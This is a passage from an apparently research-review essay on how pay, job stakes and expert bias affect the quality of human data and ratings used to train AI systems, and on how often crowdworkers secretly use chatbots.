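The refusals may have had little to do with fear of being replaced. Someone might accept $10 for data that a researcher will read but object to a company using it to train AI, whatever the effect on their income. The videos don't separate this objection from the fear of replacement. In the scripts that Cullen and colleagues printed in an earlier draft, both versions described AI doing office work, and the control version ended with a statement that AI might be able to replicate some of the viewers' tasks. Both groups heard about the threat to their work, but only the treatment group heard that their own data could contribute to it.

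A refusal to sell is also easier for a developer to deal with than a careless or incomplete answer. If the same proportions held among 1,000 people, the developer would get data from about 590 of them if it explained the purpose and 750 if it didn't. It would know how many had refused and could offer them more, but it would have no record of what a rubric writer had left out.

Refusals can still skew the remaining data, as might happen if critics of AI decline to rate it. If experienced workers think they have more to lose, beginners will be overrepresented. Paying everyone more could bring back some of the experienced workers, but the developer would also pay more for data it could have bought for $10.

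### What workers say they would do

According to the September 2025 draft, Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 full-time workers in the United States early that year. The informed group watched a two-minute animation about how AI can learn from recordings of customer calls and computer screens. Afterwards, they correctly answered an average of 1.5 out of three questions about the role of workers' data, compared with 1.0 in the control group. The animation taught them something, but many still didn't understand that role, which would tend to make the measured effects smaller than those of full awareness.

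The researchers asked whether participants would give their employer a recorded demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail or accept more monitoring. They also asked those who had useful information in personal messages or private chatbot histories whether they would share it. An index of unwillingness across these questions was 35% higher in the informed group. About 60% of participants said they had work-related information in these private sources, so an employer could lose access to a good deal of knowledge if workers acted as they said they would.

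These answers are stated intentions, given in a survey where refusing a recorded demonstration had no consequences. At work, refusing a manager's request for one could mean losing a promotion. The experiment also measured whether people expected to work more slowly or avoid monitored systems if their employer was watching. An index of these responses rose by 19%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People may be more willing to say that they would decline a request than that they would quietly do worse work, even if both are equally likely.

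Participants were far more willing to share their survey answers. When Cullen and colleagues asked whether they could use the answers from that day's survey to develop AI, the great majority in both groups agreed. The informed group was only about 3% less willing, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

Surprisingly, a quarter of the control group in the March draft refused $10 to share their data, though nearly everyone in the September draft was willing to share for nothing. But the September question covered the survey that participants were completing and didn't mention money, while the March question covered past survey data. Someone willing to share one set of answers may hesitate to share a longer history. The $10 offer may also have made people suspect that their data were worth more or that sharing them was risky. The video may have had a larger effect in March because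 it directly mentioned survey responses, while the September version was mainly about customer service and office work.

The March result is better evidence of what people do, because they gave something up by refusing. However, its 16-point difference doesn't mean that the effect of awareness grew between the drafts, because the researchers had changed what they asked for and what they offered in return.

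In the September experiment, the researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey designed to train an AI on their background and preferences. The informed group asked for $13 (25%) more than the control group. When participants were reminded that a high price might lead the researchers to use other people's data instead, the difference fell to $4 (10%). The $13 difference wasn't statistically significant, so neither it nor the apparent effect of the reminder is strong evidence. The pattern is still plausible, because a person who knows that data are valuable will ask for more, but not much more if thousands of others can supply similar data.

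The informed group was also more likely to reject the idea that paying people's wages entitles employers to own recordings of how those people work. In the control group, 5.8% strongly disagreed with this idea, compared with almost twice that proportion among those who had watched the treatment video.

### What a test of label quality would need

None of these experiments measured how the threat of replacement affects the accuracy of labels. Treiman and colleagues measured choices with no correct answer, and Cullen and colleagues measured willingness to supply data. A direct test would have to give similar people the same labelling task and vary only how the finished system would affect their work.

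A data firm with two real projects could run such a test without lying to anyone. For example, it might ask translators to rate the same set of translations, either for a system that would replace human translators or for one that would help them check their own work. The firm would assign the translators at random, tell them what their ratings were for, and pay both groups the same. It could then compare their ratings with answers that independent experts had agreed on beforehand.

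The test would need to be fairly large. If the threat of replacement reduced accuracy from 90% to 87%, the firm would need about 1,800 labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. In practice it would need more because labels from the same person tend to be alike, so 18 translators with 100 labels each would provide much less information than 1,800 translators with one label each.

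Accuracy on ratings would still not measure what experts leave out when they write rubrics or demonstrations. To test for this, the firm could give each translator private notes on a difficult text, including several traps that a beginner would miss, then ask them to write a guide for the AI and count how many of the traps each guide mentioned. Because the firm had supplied the notes, it would know that the translator could have included any missing trap, but not whether they had left it out on purpose or forgotten it. Random assignment helps with this too, because people in both groups should forget traps at about the same rate.

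## Experiments on pay and label quality

Pay is the easiest stake for researchers to vary. They can give similar people the same task, offer some of them more money and compare everyone's answers with the correct ones. Many have done this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents or dollars. An employer there can reject work it considers poor, and the worker then earns nothing for that work and their approval rating falls.

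### More money, more labels

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2009 that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. In one experiment, people put images from traffic cameras in chronological order at one of three rates of pay. In a lecture covered by The Pennsylvania Gazette, Watts said that the better-paid workers did more of the task but were no more accurate. They also valued their work more highly, so they felt no better paid than the others and had no more reason to take care.

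The method of payment mattered more than the amount. Workers who had to finish a set number of items to earn anything did better work, for less money, than workers paid per item. A data firm that raises its rate from 14p to 20p a label might therefore get its labels sooner, but with the same proportion of mistakes.

In 2011 Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 ways of motivating workers and found little difference in quality. Four of the schemes tied pay to performance, but Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that these offered only 3 cents on top of base pay of 30 cents. A bonus that small would persuade few people to reread a document.

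### When a bonus improves accuracy

Ho and colleagues tested a larger bonus by asking 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. On average, workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes than those who weren't.

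Another group received the extra dollar regardless of performance, and they also found 1.3 more mistakes. This seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers didn't know how many mistakes they had to find to avoid rejection, so a larger payment gave them more to lose. Mason and Watts had given more instructions, so their workers may have been less uncertain.

To test this, Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single mistake would be enough to get paid. Among workers offered no bonus, those given this assurance found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who weren't. Removing the fear of rejection therefore reduced the number of mistakes found by about as much as the dollar bonus increased it. This fits the economic condition for careful work, which depends on what a worker stands to lose.

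The performance bonus improved quality more cheaply, because just under half of the workers earned it. Each extra mistake found cost about 36 cents with the bonus, compared with 77 cents when everyone got the dollar.

These differences only just reached statistical significance, but a second experiment with 585 new workers gave a similar result. In that experiment, workers did better with a target of 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up. Workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than those who had to find five, even though 25% of the 20 mistakes is also five. They didn't know how many mistakes the article contained, so they may have aimed higher to be safe.

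In a further comparison, a 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, which may explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen's 3 cents had so little effect. Bonuses of 50 cents and a dollar both helped. Overall, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found, though the benefit shrank as the bonus grew.

### Tasks where trying harder doesn't help

Ho and colleagues offered the same dollar bonus for three other tasks, with mixed results:

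| Task | Condition for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Extra accuracy per minute spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Find 75% of the mistakes others found | 1.3 more mistakes found out of 20 | 0.42 mistakes |
| Comparing 20 pairs of pictures | Judge 80% of the pairs correctly | Better than every group without the bonus | 0.17 pairs |
| Copying out handwriting | Copy 90% of the words correctly | No clear effect | No clear link |
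| Transcribing accented speech | Transcribe 80%, 85% or 90% of the words correctly | No clear effect | No clear link |

The bonus helped on the two tasks where people who took longer did better. Workers copying handwriting got 95% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. Those transcribing speech got only 75% right, but they probably couldn't make out the remaining words no matter how many times they listened.

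Time is an imperfect measure of effort, and people who work slowly may differ from others in many ways. Still, the explanation is consistent with an earlier review of 74 papers, in which Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found that performance pay improved results on tasks where effort helps, such as memorising and clerical work.

The same distinction should apply to AI feedback. A rater can check whether a chatbot has invented a court case by looking the case up, so a bonus might well lead raters to catch more invented cases. But a rater without legal training who compares two readings of a contract may do no better by spending more time on them. Hiring a lawyer would help the developer more than paying a bonus, although the lawyer might have a stake in the result.

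### Checks and comparisons with other workers

The handwriting and speech tasks also tested a form of gold question. Workers knew that the researchers would check one of two handwriting samples, or five of ten recordings, against known answers, but they didn't know which. Accuracy didn't clearly improve, because the checks couldn't make workers more skilled. A firm could still use such checks to decide whose labels to keep.

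Each worker did only one short task, so nobody had time to learn what the checks looked like, whereas contractors on a long project do have time. Suppose a rater labels 200 items a day and 5% of them are gold questions. A firm with 200 gold questions would have to start repeating them after 20 working days, or sooner if raters share the ones they've noticed. If raters came to recognise four out of five gold questions, a 2% chance of catching a careless label would fall to 0.4%, and the future earnings a rater must have at risk in the earlier example would rise from $75 to $375.

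The proofreading bonus, a simple peer-based payment that depended on other workers' answers, increased the share of mistakes found by about 6.5 percentage points. Shaw, Horton and Chen tried four performance-based schemes, and only the one that penalised workers who disagreed with others made a statistically significant difference. One success in four could be luck, but it suggests that even a small payment might work if it depends on other workers' answers.

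These experiments didn't give workers an outside reason to prefer a particular answer, so the results can't show whether peer-based payments would stop lawyers from approving every answer that recommends hiring a lawyer.

A firm could also pay people according to what an AI learns from them. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants recruited through Prolific tried to work out when an AI assistant was wrong. The researchers planned to have a second AI copy each person's approach on new questions. They promised some participants £6 if copying their approach raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Others could earn only recognition and a chance to join later studies.

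Such a payment rewards people for explaining their method clearly, which checking individual answers doesn't do, and gives them a stake in the system's success. However, £6 would do little to reassure someone who expects the system to take their job.

### Careful work when a chatbot can do it

In 2015, a proofreader who wanted to find more mistakes had to read more carefully. Today they could paste the article into a chatbot and get a nearly complete list in under a minute. A bonus would encourage this, and the firm would pay an extra dollar for a list it could have got directly from the chatbot. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot to see whether people who take longer do better work, but its results could now be misleading, because the fastest workers might submit the best lists.

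Using a program to find spelling mistakes makes little difference to the result. But when a developer wants to know which of two explanations tenants find clearer, a rater who pastes both into a chatbot reports the chatbot's choice instead. If many raters use the same chatbot, their labels will also share its errors.

Gold questions may be poor at catching annotators who use a chatbot to answer. Someone who clicks at random between two answers will fail about half of them, but a chatbot should pass most questions with a clear answer. Liu and colleagues' method could make the problem worse because it chooses the pairs about which a reward model is most confident, and those are probably also the easiest for a chatbot. The older experiments are still useful evidence about what motivates people, but a firm can no longer use their measured gains in accuracy to predict how much human judgement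 a bonus will buy.

### Doubts about AI and finding its mistakes

Firms also ask people to check an AI's labels instead of labeling from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop*. They paid 2,784 people in the United States £1.95 each to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would earn another 75p.

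The bonus didn't improve accuracy. It averaged only 7.5p per person, or about 4% of the basic fee, and anyone who doubted they could reach the top tenth had little reason to try. Extra effort may not have helped much anyway. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Total time was almost unrelated to accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for other differences.

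Half of the participants also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, presumably to save work, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The requirement changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number. That change could still matter for training, because accepted errors would reinforce what the AI already does.

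About 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a separate survey a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, and people who are good at spotting errors may have become sceptical because they have seen so many.

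The choice of figures also favoured sceptics. Beck and colleagues calculated accuracy from the last seven figures, four of which were wrong, so rejecting all seven would have scored 57% and accepting all seven would have scored 43%. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, which would lower their accuracy more if the AI were usually right.

Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is right 76% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 71% and the enthusiast's rises to 78%. A developer whose AI is usually right might get more accurate labels from the enthusiast, but would miss more of the errors it most needs to find.

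None of these participants, even those who disliked AI, had anything to gain if the AI did badly. But attitudes and stakes may often go together. A translator who expects to be replaced has a reason to be sceptical of AI, and an engineer with shares in the company has a reason to be enthusiastic. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems, because they tend to view AI favourably. Most of the participants hadn't taken the survey, and they were about as accurate as those who liked AI. A developer that hires whoever is available may therefore get reviewers who trust its system too much.

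### Whether pay weakens other motives

A very small bonus may lead to worse performance than no bonus. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 students 50 questions like those in IQ tests. All received 60 Israeli shekels for taking part. One group got nothing more, while the others got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer (a shekel was then worth about 29 US cents). The students offered 0.1 shekels did significantly worse than those who got no bonus. Those offered 1 or 3 shekels did best, with almost identical results.

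The median student in the 0.1-shekel group got 24 answers right, compared with 37 in the 1-shekel group, according to figures that Decision Science News quotes. That gap of 13 is as wide as the one between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the 1-shekel group.

Many psychologists would say the result was poor because payment crowded out another motive. A student who would have tried hard out of pride or curiosity might try less once a trivial fee makes the test feel like badly paid work.

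Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI training in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*. They argue that data firms have put speed and scale ahead of contributors' own reasons for doing the work. In their view, contributors who care only about payment will take shortcuts, such as handing the task to a chatbot. Firms then add more rewards and tighter checks, which weaken contributors' interest further. Santy and colleagues recommend using money sparingly and designing work that people want to do.

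In an earlier draft, *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked to draw. The researchers promised some of the children a reward for drawing. Those children later spent less of their free time drawing than the others, and the pictures they had drawn for the reward were slightly worse. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia, whose unpaid editors produce some of the internet's most useful text.

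Wikipedia is weaker evidence than the children's drawings because its editors choose subjects that interest them, and nobody has shown that the same people would write worse articles if they were paid. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues found that paid crowdworkers could be as accurate as volunteers on a difficult real-world task. The payment method also affected quality, even when the total cost was similar.

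The largest experiment on this question found no crowding out. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort*, divided participants into 18 groups of about 550 and had them press two keys alternately as fast as they could. A piece rate of 1 cent raised output by 33% compared with no piece rate, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. Even a rate of a tenth of a cent raised it by 24%, though Gneezy and Rustichini's result suggests that such a small payment might do harm.

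The tasks may explain the difference. Hardly anyone takes pride in pressing keys the way students can in solving a puzzle, so there was little pride for the money to crowd out. DellaVigna and Pope also measured speed, whereas AI developers usually need good judgement. Crowding out is probably a minor problem for someone who labels pictures at 14p each and would stop if the pay stopped. It could be more serious for a doctor who wants to correct dangerous medical advice and is paid 50 cents per correction.

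In their draft, Santy and colleagues suggest collecting data through games, since people play them without pay. Thousands of players of the ESP Game, launched in 2004, produced millions of image labels because they enjoyed it. But Santy and colleagues acknowledge that few such games have lasted, and it would be hard to turn checking a tax return into a game. They also suggest rewarding people afterwards, so that they don't work with the reward in mind. That might work once, but contributors would expect a reward the next time.

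Not paying people for feedback wouldn't remove their other stakes, and might give those stakes more influence. Someone who rates political answers without pay may do it because they want the chatbot to share their politics. Unpaid contributors can also change their minds about helping. Some users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, altered or deleted their own posts to hinder an AI company's training after learning that others would profit from them.

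## Studies of experts who judge their own competitors

A hospital that wants to know how well an AI system reads scans will probably ask radiologists, since few other people can tell. But radiologists may lose work if the system is good, like Carmichael's professors without tenure. The hospital could instead ask people with nothing at stake, but they might miss the system's mistakes. The better choice depends on how much the interested experts know and how much their interests bias their judgments. Economists have tried to measure both in research funding, where scientists help decide which of their colleagues and rivals get money.

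### Favouritism and knowledge in grant review

Committees of working scientists score grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

A draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covers almost 100,000 applications for the NIH's main research grant, which averages $1.7 million. Li counted an applicant's work as related to a reviewer's if the reviewer had cited it in the previous five years. But good scientists are cited more often, so they would win more grants even if reviewers had no favourites. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members, who serve for four years and do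 most of the initial assessments, have more influence than temporary members but similar scientific records.

Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, so many publish it even if they don't get the grant. Li matched applications to papers that came out soon afterwards and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

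Each extra permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was unrelated to the quality of the application. However, the committees were better at recognising good work in their members' own areas. An application whose research would later earn 100 more citations had a chance of funding 0.67 points higher if no permanent member worked in the area, and 1.09 points higher if at least one did.

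Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 of 93,558 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a figure of around 3% for the published version of the study. The experts' knowledge therefore improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, but this could easily reverse where experts have more to gain from a particular verdict.

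Reviewers also favoured work like their own, which is the opposite of the bias a hospital would fear from radiologists. They may have done so because attention to a field benefits everyone in it, whereas a radiologist may benefit if the AI fails. Li's estimate is an average, so some reviewers could still have marked down close rivals. NIH rules had already excluded applicants' co-authors and colleagues, so the study measured only the bias among the remaining reviewers.

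### Why close experts may be harsher

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that experts gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The team ran a competition for research ideas about endocrine disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 established researchers scored about 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, on a scale from 1 to 10. The evaluators worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

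The researchers measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. If the organisers had relied only on the closest evaluators, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking.

Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that evaluators were marking down competitors. A proposal should threaten an evaluator most when it is both close to their work and highly original, but such proposals got no extra penalty. Scores fell steadily with closeness instead of dropping sharply for the closest proposals, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike. The researchers concluded that close experts notice more problems. Outsiders can often see a project's promise without having the specialist knowledge needed to see why its method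 won't work.

These tests of motive are indirect, and the evaluators had little to fear from the applicants, who had published about a tenth as much on average. A freelance translator who rates translation software may have far more to lose. The study also had no measure of the proposals' actual quality, so it cannot show that the harsher scores were more accurate.

These results may differ from Li's because names were hidden. The NIH reviewers in Li's study knew who had applied and discussed the applications together, which gave them more opportunity to help people whose work they liked.

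The harshness of experts close to a subject can distort AI feedback even when the experts are honest. Suppose a developer sends one model's medical answers to specialists and another's to general practitioners. The first model could get lower scores just because its judges noticed more flaws. Having the same person compare both models' answers avoids this problem.

### Trained writers against ordinary readers

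In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers to judge work that competes with their own. They recruited 28 people from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words written in the style of an award-winning author. They gave AI models released in 2024 the same instructions and sample passages. In a second condition, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

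The same writers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI. They weren't told which was which, and they never judged their own work. A group of 516 college-educated readers compared the pairs too. The percentages show how often each group preferred the AI's excerpt:

| AI system | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and samples only | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
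| Instructions and samples only | Better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Trained on the author's books | Closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on the author's books | Better written? | 58% | 70% |

(The percentages in the first two rows follow from the odds ratios in the paper.)

In the second condition, the writers preferred the AI's work to that of their own peers, even though the trained systems could produce the raw text of a novel for a median of $81, while the writers would have charged about $25,000. This makes it less likely that they preferred human work in the first condition out of self-protection.

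The writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. In the first condition, the writers' agreement on writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This suggests the writers were responding to something real in the text, though they could have shared a prejudice instead.

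The blinding may not have worked equally well in both conditions. A program for detecting AI text caught 97% of the excerpts from the first condition but only 3% of those from the second. In the first, the writers tended to reject the excerpts that the program was most confident were AI-generated, while the readers were much less sensitive to this. The writers may have recognised machine prose and marked it down, which would have been much harder in the second condition. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between how detectable an excerpt was and how much the writers disliked it, so the writers were at least partly reacting to bad prose. But either a dislike of clichés or a dislike of machine writing could have produced the same choices in both conditions.

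Research on translation has found a similar gap between experts and others. Antonio Toral and colleagues reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human translations from machine ones. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark each error and its severity. The translators clearly preferred human translations and ranked the competing systems quite differently from crowdworkers. Marking errors makes it easier to check for self-protection, because another translator can judge whether each one is real. The systems in both studies are old, so the results are better evidence about the judges than about current machine translation.

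### Doctors who don't know what they are rating

Medical studies often hide the source of an answer from the doctors who rate it, but this doesn't always work. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT's advice on medicines with physicians' advice, all three evaluators could reliably tell which answers came from the AI. The physicians' answers did better. The evaluators were also authors of the paper, so they may have had expectations about the result.

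*A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, a study of questions about a heart disease, went further and didn't tell evaluators that AI had written any of the answers. Cardiologists and non-specialists compared answers to 71 questions, and the AI did better overall. The studies' different results can't be attributed to blinding alone, because the systems, questions and judges also differed.

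Some doctors find AI writing hard to recognise. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists each read 60 research abstracts, 45 of them written by AI. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts but also mistook 37.6% of the human ones for AI. Doctors who can't tell the two apart can't consistently favour their own profession, even if they want to.

Experts who can't tell AI work from human work may still favour whatever they think is human. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice about as well as chance, and gave similar ratings to AI and expert advice. But they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

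This may not be bias, because the clinicians could have decided that the advice was good and then guessed that an expert wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found a similar link in art, where people tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whatever the true source. According to the paper, ratings and guesses will be linked whichever researchers ask for first. To find out whether a belief about the source changes the rating, researchers have to assign the label themselves.

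### What an AI label changes

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed 556 participants passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or false ones. The labels shifted participants' judgements by 13.7 percentage points in favour of the text labelled as human. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants also gave better overall ratings to comments labelled as a person's work than to comments labelled as an AI's, even though they used AI often.

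Most of these people had no obvious reason to fear for their jobs. They may have assumed that the AI's text took no effort. *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests that this assumption could make readers enjoy a story less, even if every word is the same.

AI judges show the same bias against work labelled as AI, even though they have no careers to protect. Haverals gave the test to 13 AI models, and the labels shifted their judgements by 34.3 points, about two and a half times as much as they shifted the humans' judgements. The models may have learned the bias from human writing and from the preference data used to train them. If so, raters who marked down work labelled as AI have passed their bias on to models that now rate other AI systems.

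In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers rated research papers lower when told that AI had done all the work, but not when told that it had only assisted. The penalty varied from paper to paper, so it could change their ranking.

A rater could defend some penalty if AI answers often contain invented sources and there is no time to check them, because the label is then useful information. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* argues that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely instead of lowering the rating. That is good advice for a rater with enough time, but someone paid 14p per rating probably won't follow it.

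In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not.

This pattern is consistent with self-protection, since AI that reads X-rays competes more directly with radiologists than with other physicians. It is also consistent with radiologists knowing more about how such systems fail, or taking more pride in their skill. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse regardless of its label, so the radiologists' ratings were a misleading guide to how well they could resist bad advice from an AI.

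### How to separate skill from self-protection

Suppose professional translators give a machine translation an average of 6 out of 10 when they don't know its source and 5 when they do, while bilingual readers with no stake give it 7 and 6.5. The translators' blind rating may be a point lower because they notice errors that the readers miss, and a firm can check this by asking the translators to mark the errors. Knowing the source lowers the translators' rating by one point and the readers' by half a point. Only the extra half point suggests something specific to translators, and it could come from bad experiences with translation software as easily as from fear for their jobs.

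To test for fear, researchers would have to vary what the translators stand to lose while showing them all the same label. None of the studies of AI work described above did this. Professional self-interest is a reasonable suspicion, but these studies don't establish it.

Even in the blind comparison, translators may recognise the machine's style and let it affect their judgements. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians rated each answer's quality and then guessed whether it came from a human or an AI. Guesses no better than chance suggest that the blinding worked. If they are much better than chance, the researchers could have a person rewrite the texts in a common style, although this might also remove some of the faults they wanted the experts to find.

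Much of this research compares AI work with human work, but reward models often learn from comparisons between two AI answers, where evaluators have no colleague to favour. A radiologist could still harm the system by picking the worse of two AI reports, but that requires deliberate misreporting, which is a bigger step than judging AI work slightly more harshly.

### Rubrics that reflect a profession's habits

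Experts also influence grading when they write the rubric. An accountant who writes one for tax advice decides what counts as a good answer before seeing any answers, so hiding where the answers came from doesn't remove this influence. The accountant may require a full list of exceptions because it protects accountants from complaints, while most clients would rather know what to do and by when.

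Some of these results make it plausible that rubric writers favour their profession's usual methods, though none of the studies above tested whether they favour the profession itself. After adjusting for other features of the proposals and their authors, Boudreau and colleagues still found that the most original proposals got lower scores. They suggest that experts misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know, though the most original ideas may also have been worse on average. A rubric based on standard practice could likewise give no credit for a sound method that the profession doesn't use.

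Experts may also honestly want something different from the people who will use the system. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers slightly preferred the writing of the AI given only instructions and samples, while trained writers strongly preferred their peers' writing. A model trained on a rubric of the writers' preferences would have moved away from what most of those readers liked. This could happen even if the writers had no stake in the outcome.

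OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, offers some evidence against crude favouritism, in which experts write criteria that only their own profession can meet. It uses tens of thousands of criteria written by 262 physicians, yet answers that physicians wrote without AI scored lower than those of the best models at the time. But models tend to write long answers, which can satisfy more criteria. A rubric can also favour a profession without giving its members high scores, for example by rewarding models that send every patient to a doctor, which creates work for doctors.

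A developer can read a rubric and question its criteria, which is harder to do with a rater's private reasons for a score. It could have lawyers and tenants' advisers write separate rubrics for the same questions, then look at the criteria that appear in only one. If only the lawyers give points for recommending a lawyer, the developer can remove that criterion and see which answers move up. To find out whether those answers are better for tenants, the developer could follow up real cases. Comparing rubrics won't reveal a criterion that both groups left out. The comparison is also less informative if the experts have another reason to choose unusual criteria, such as being paid for questions that current models fail.

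## Audits and press investigations of paid AI training work

Experts who judge AI answers may be biased, but they do read the answers. Other contributors paste the task into a chatbot and submit its output. This kind of low-effort labelling barely existed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and researchers have been trying to measure it since.

### How often crowdworkers use a chatbot

An early estimate came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. Off-the-shelf AI-text detectors did badly on such summaries. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own detector on summaries that people had written for an older study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote for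 the same task. It classified new examples with 99% accuracy.

The detector classed 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) counting only near-certain cases. The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, which the detector didn't use. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. But the sample was small, so the margins of error for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%, and the task was unusually well suited to chatbots.

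The team repeated the task on Prolific that July and again estimated AI use at about a third. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 720 people, that tried to discourage it. Estimated use fell from 28% to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Thirty-one workers revealed their AI use, for example by pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

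The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' important keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were much more similar to each other. A firm that scored summaries on completeness would have preferred the AI-written ones and lost the variety it was paying people to provide.

The newest and largest measurement is far lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They found conversations that took place during a study and helped to answer it in 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no sign of an increase. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but the 5% who did so most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

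This figure leaves out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the participants used more than once a month. It also covers every kind of study, including many short questionnaires where clicking an answer is probably quicker than asking ChatGPT. Work for AI developers may be closer to the medical summaries, since contractors often write long answers and explain their ratings. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks. More than half of the assisted submissions included a personal or subjective answer, such as an opinion or an evaluation, which is the kind of answer developers want from raters.

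Cheating carried almost no penalty. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the workers' chats showed that the instructions had banned AI. Workers who strictly followed the economic condition for careful work would have used ChatGPT whenever it saved them time. Most did nearly all their work without it, so conscience or habit must have influenced them, unless ChatGPT saved them very little time.

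### The limits of detection

Rates also differ greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group, counting anyone who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk responses came from closely related internet addresses, so some of those respondents may have been working together.

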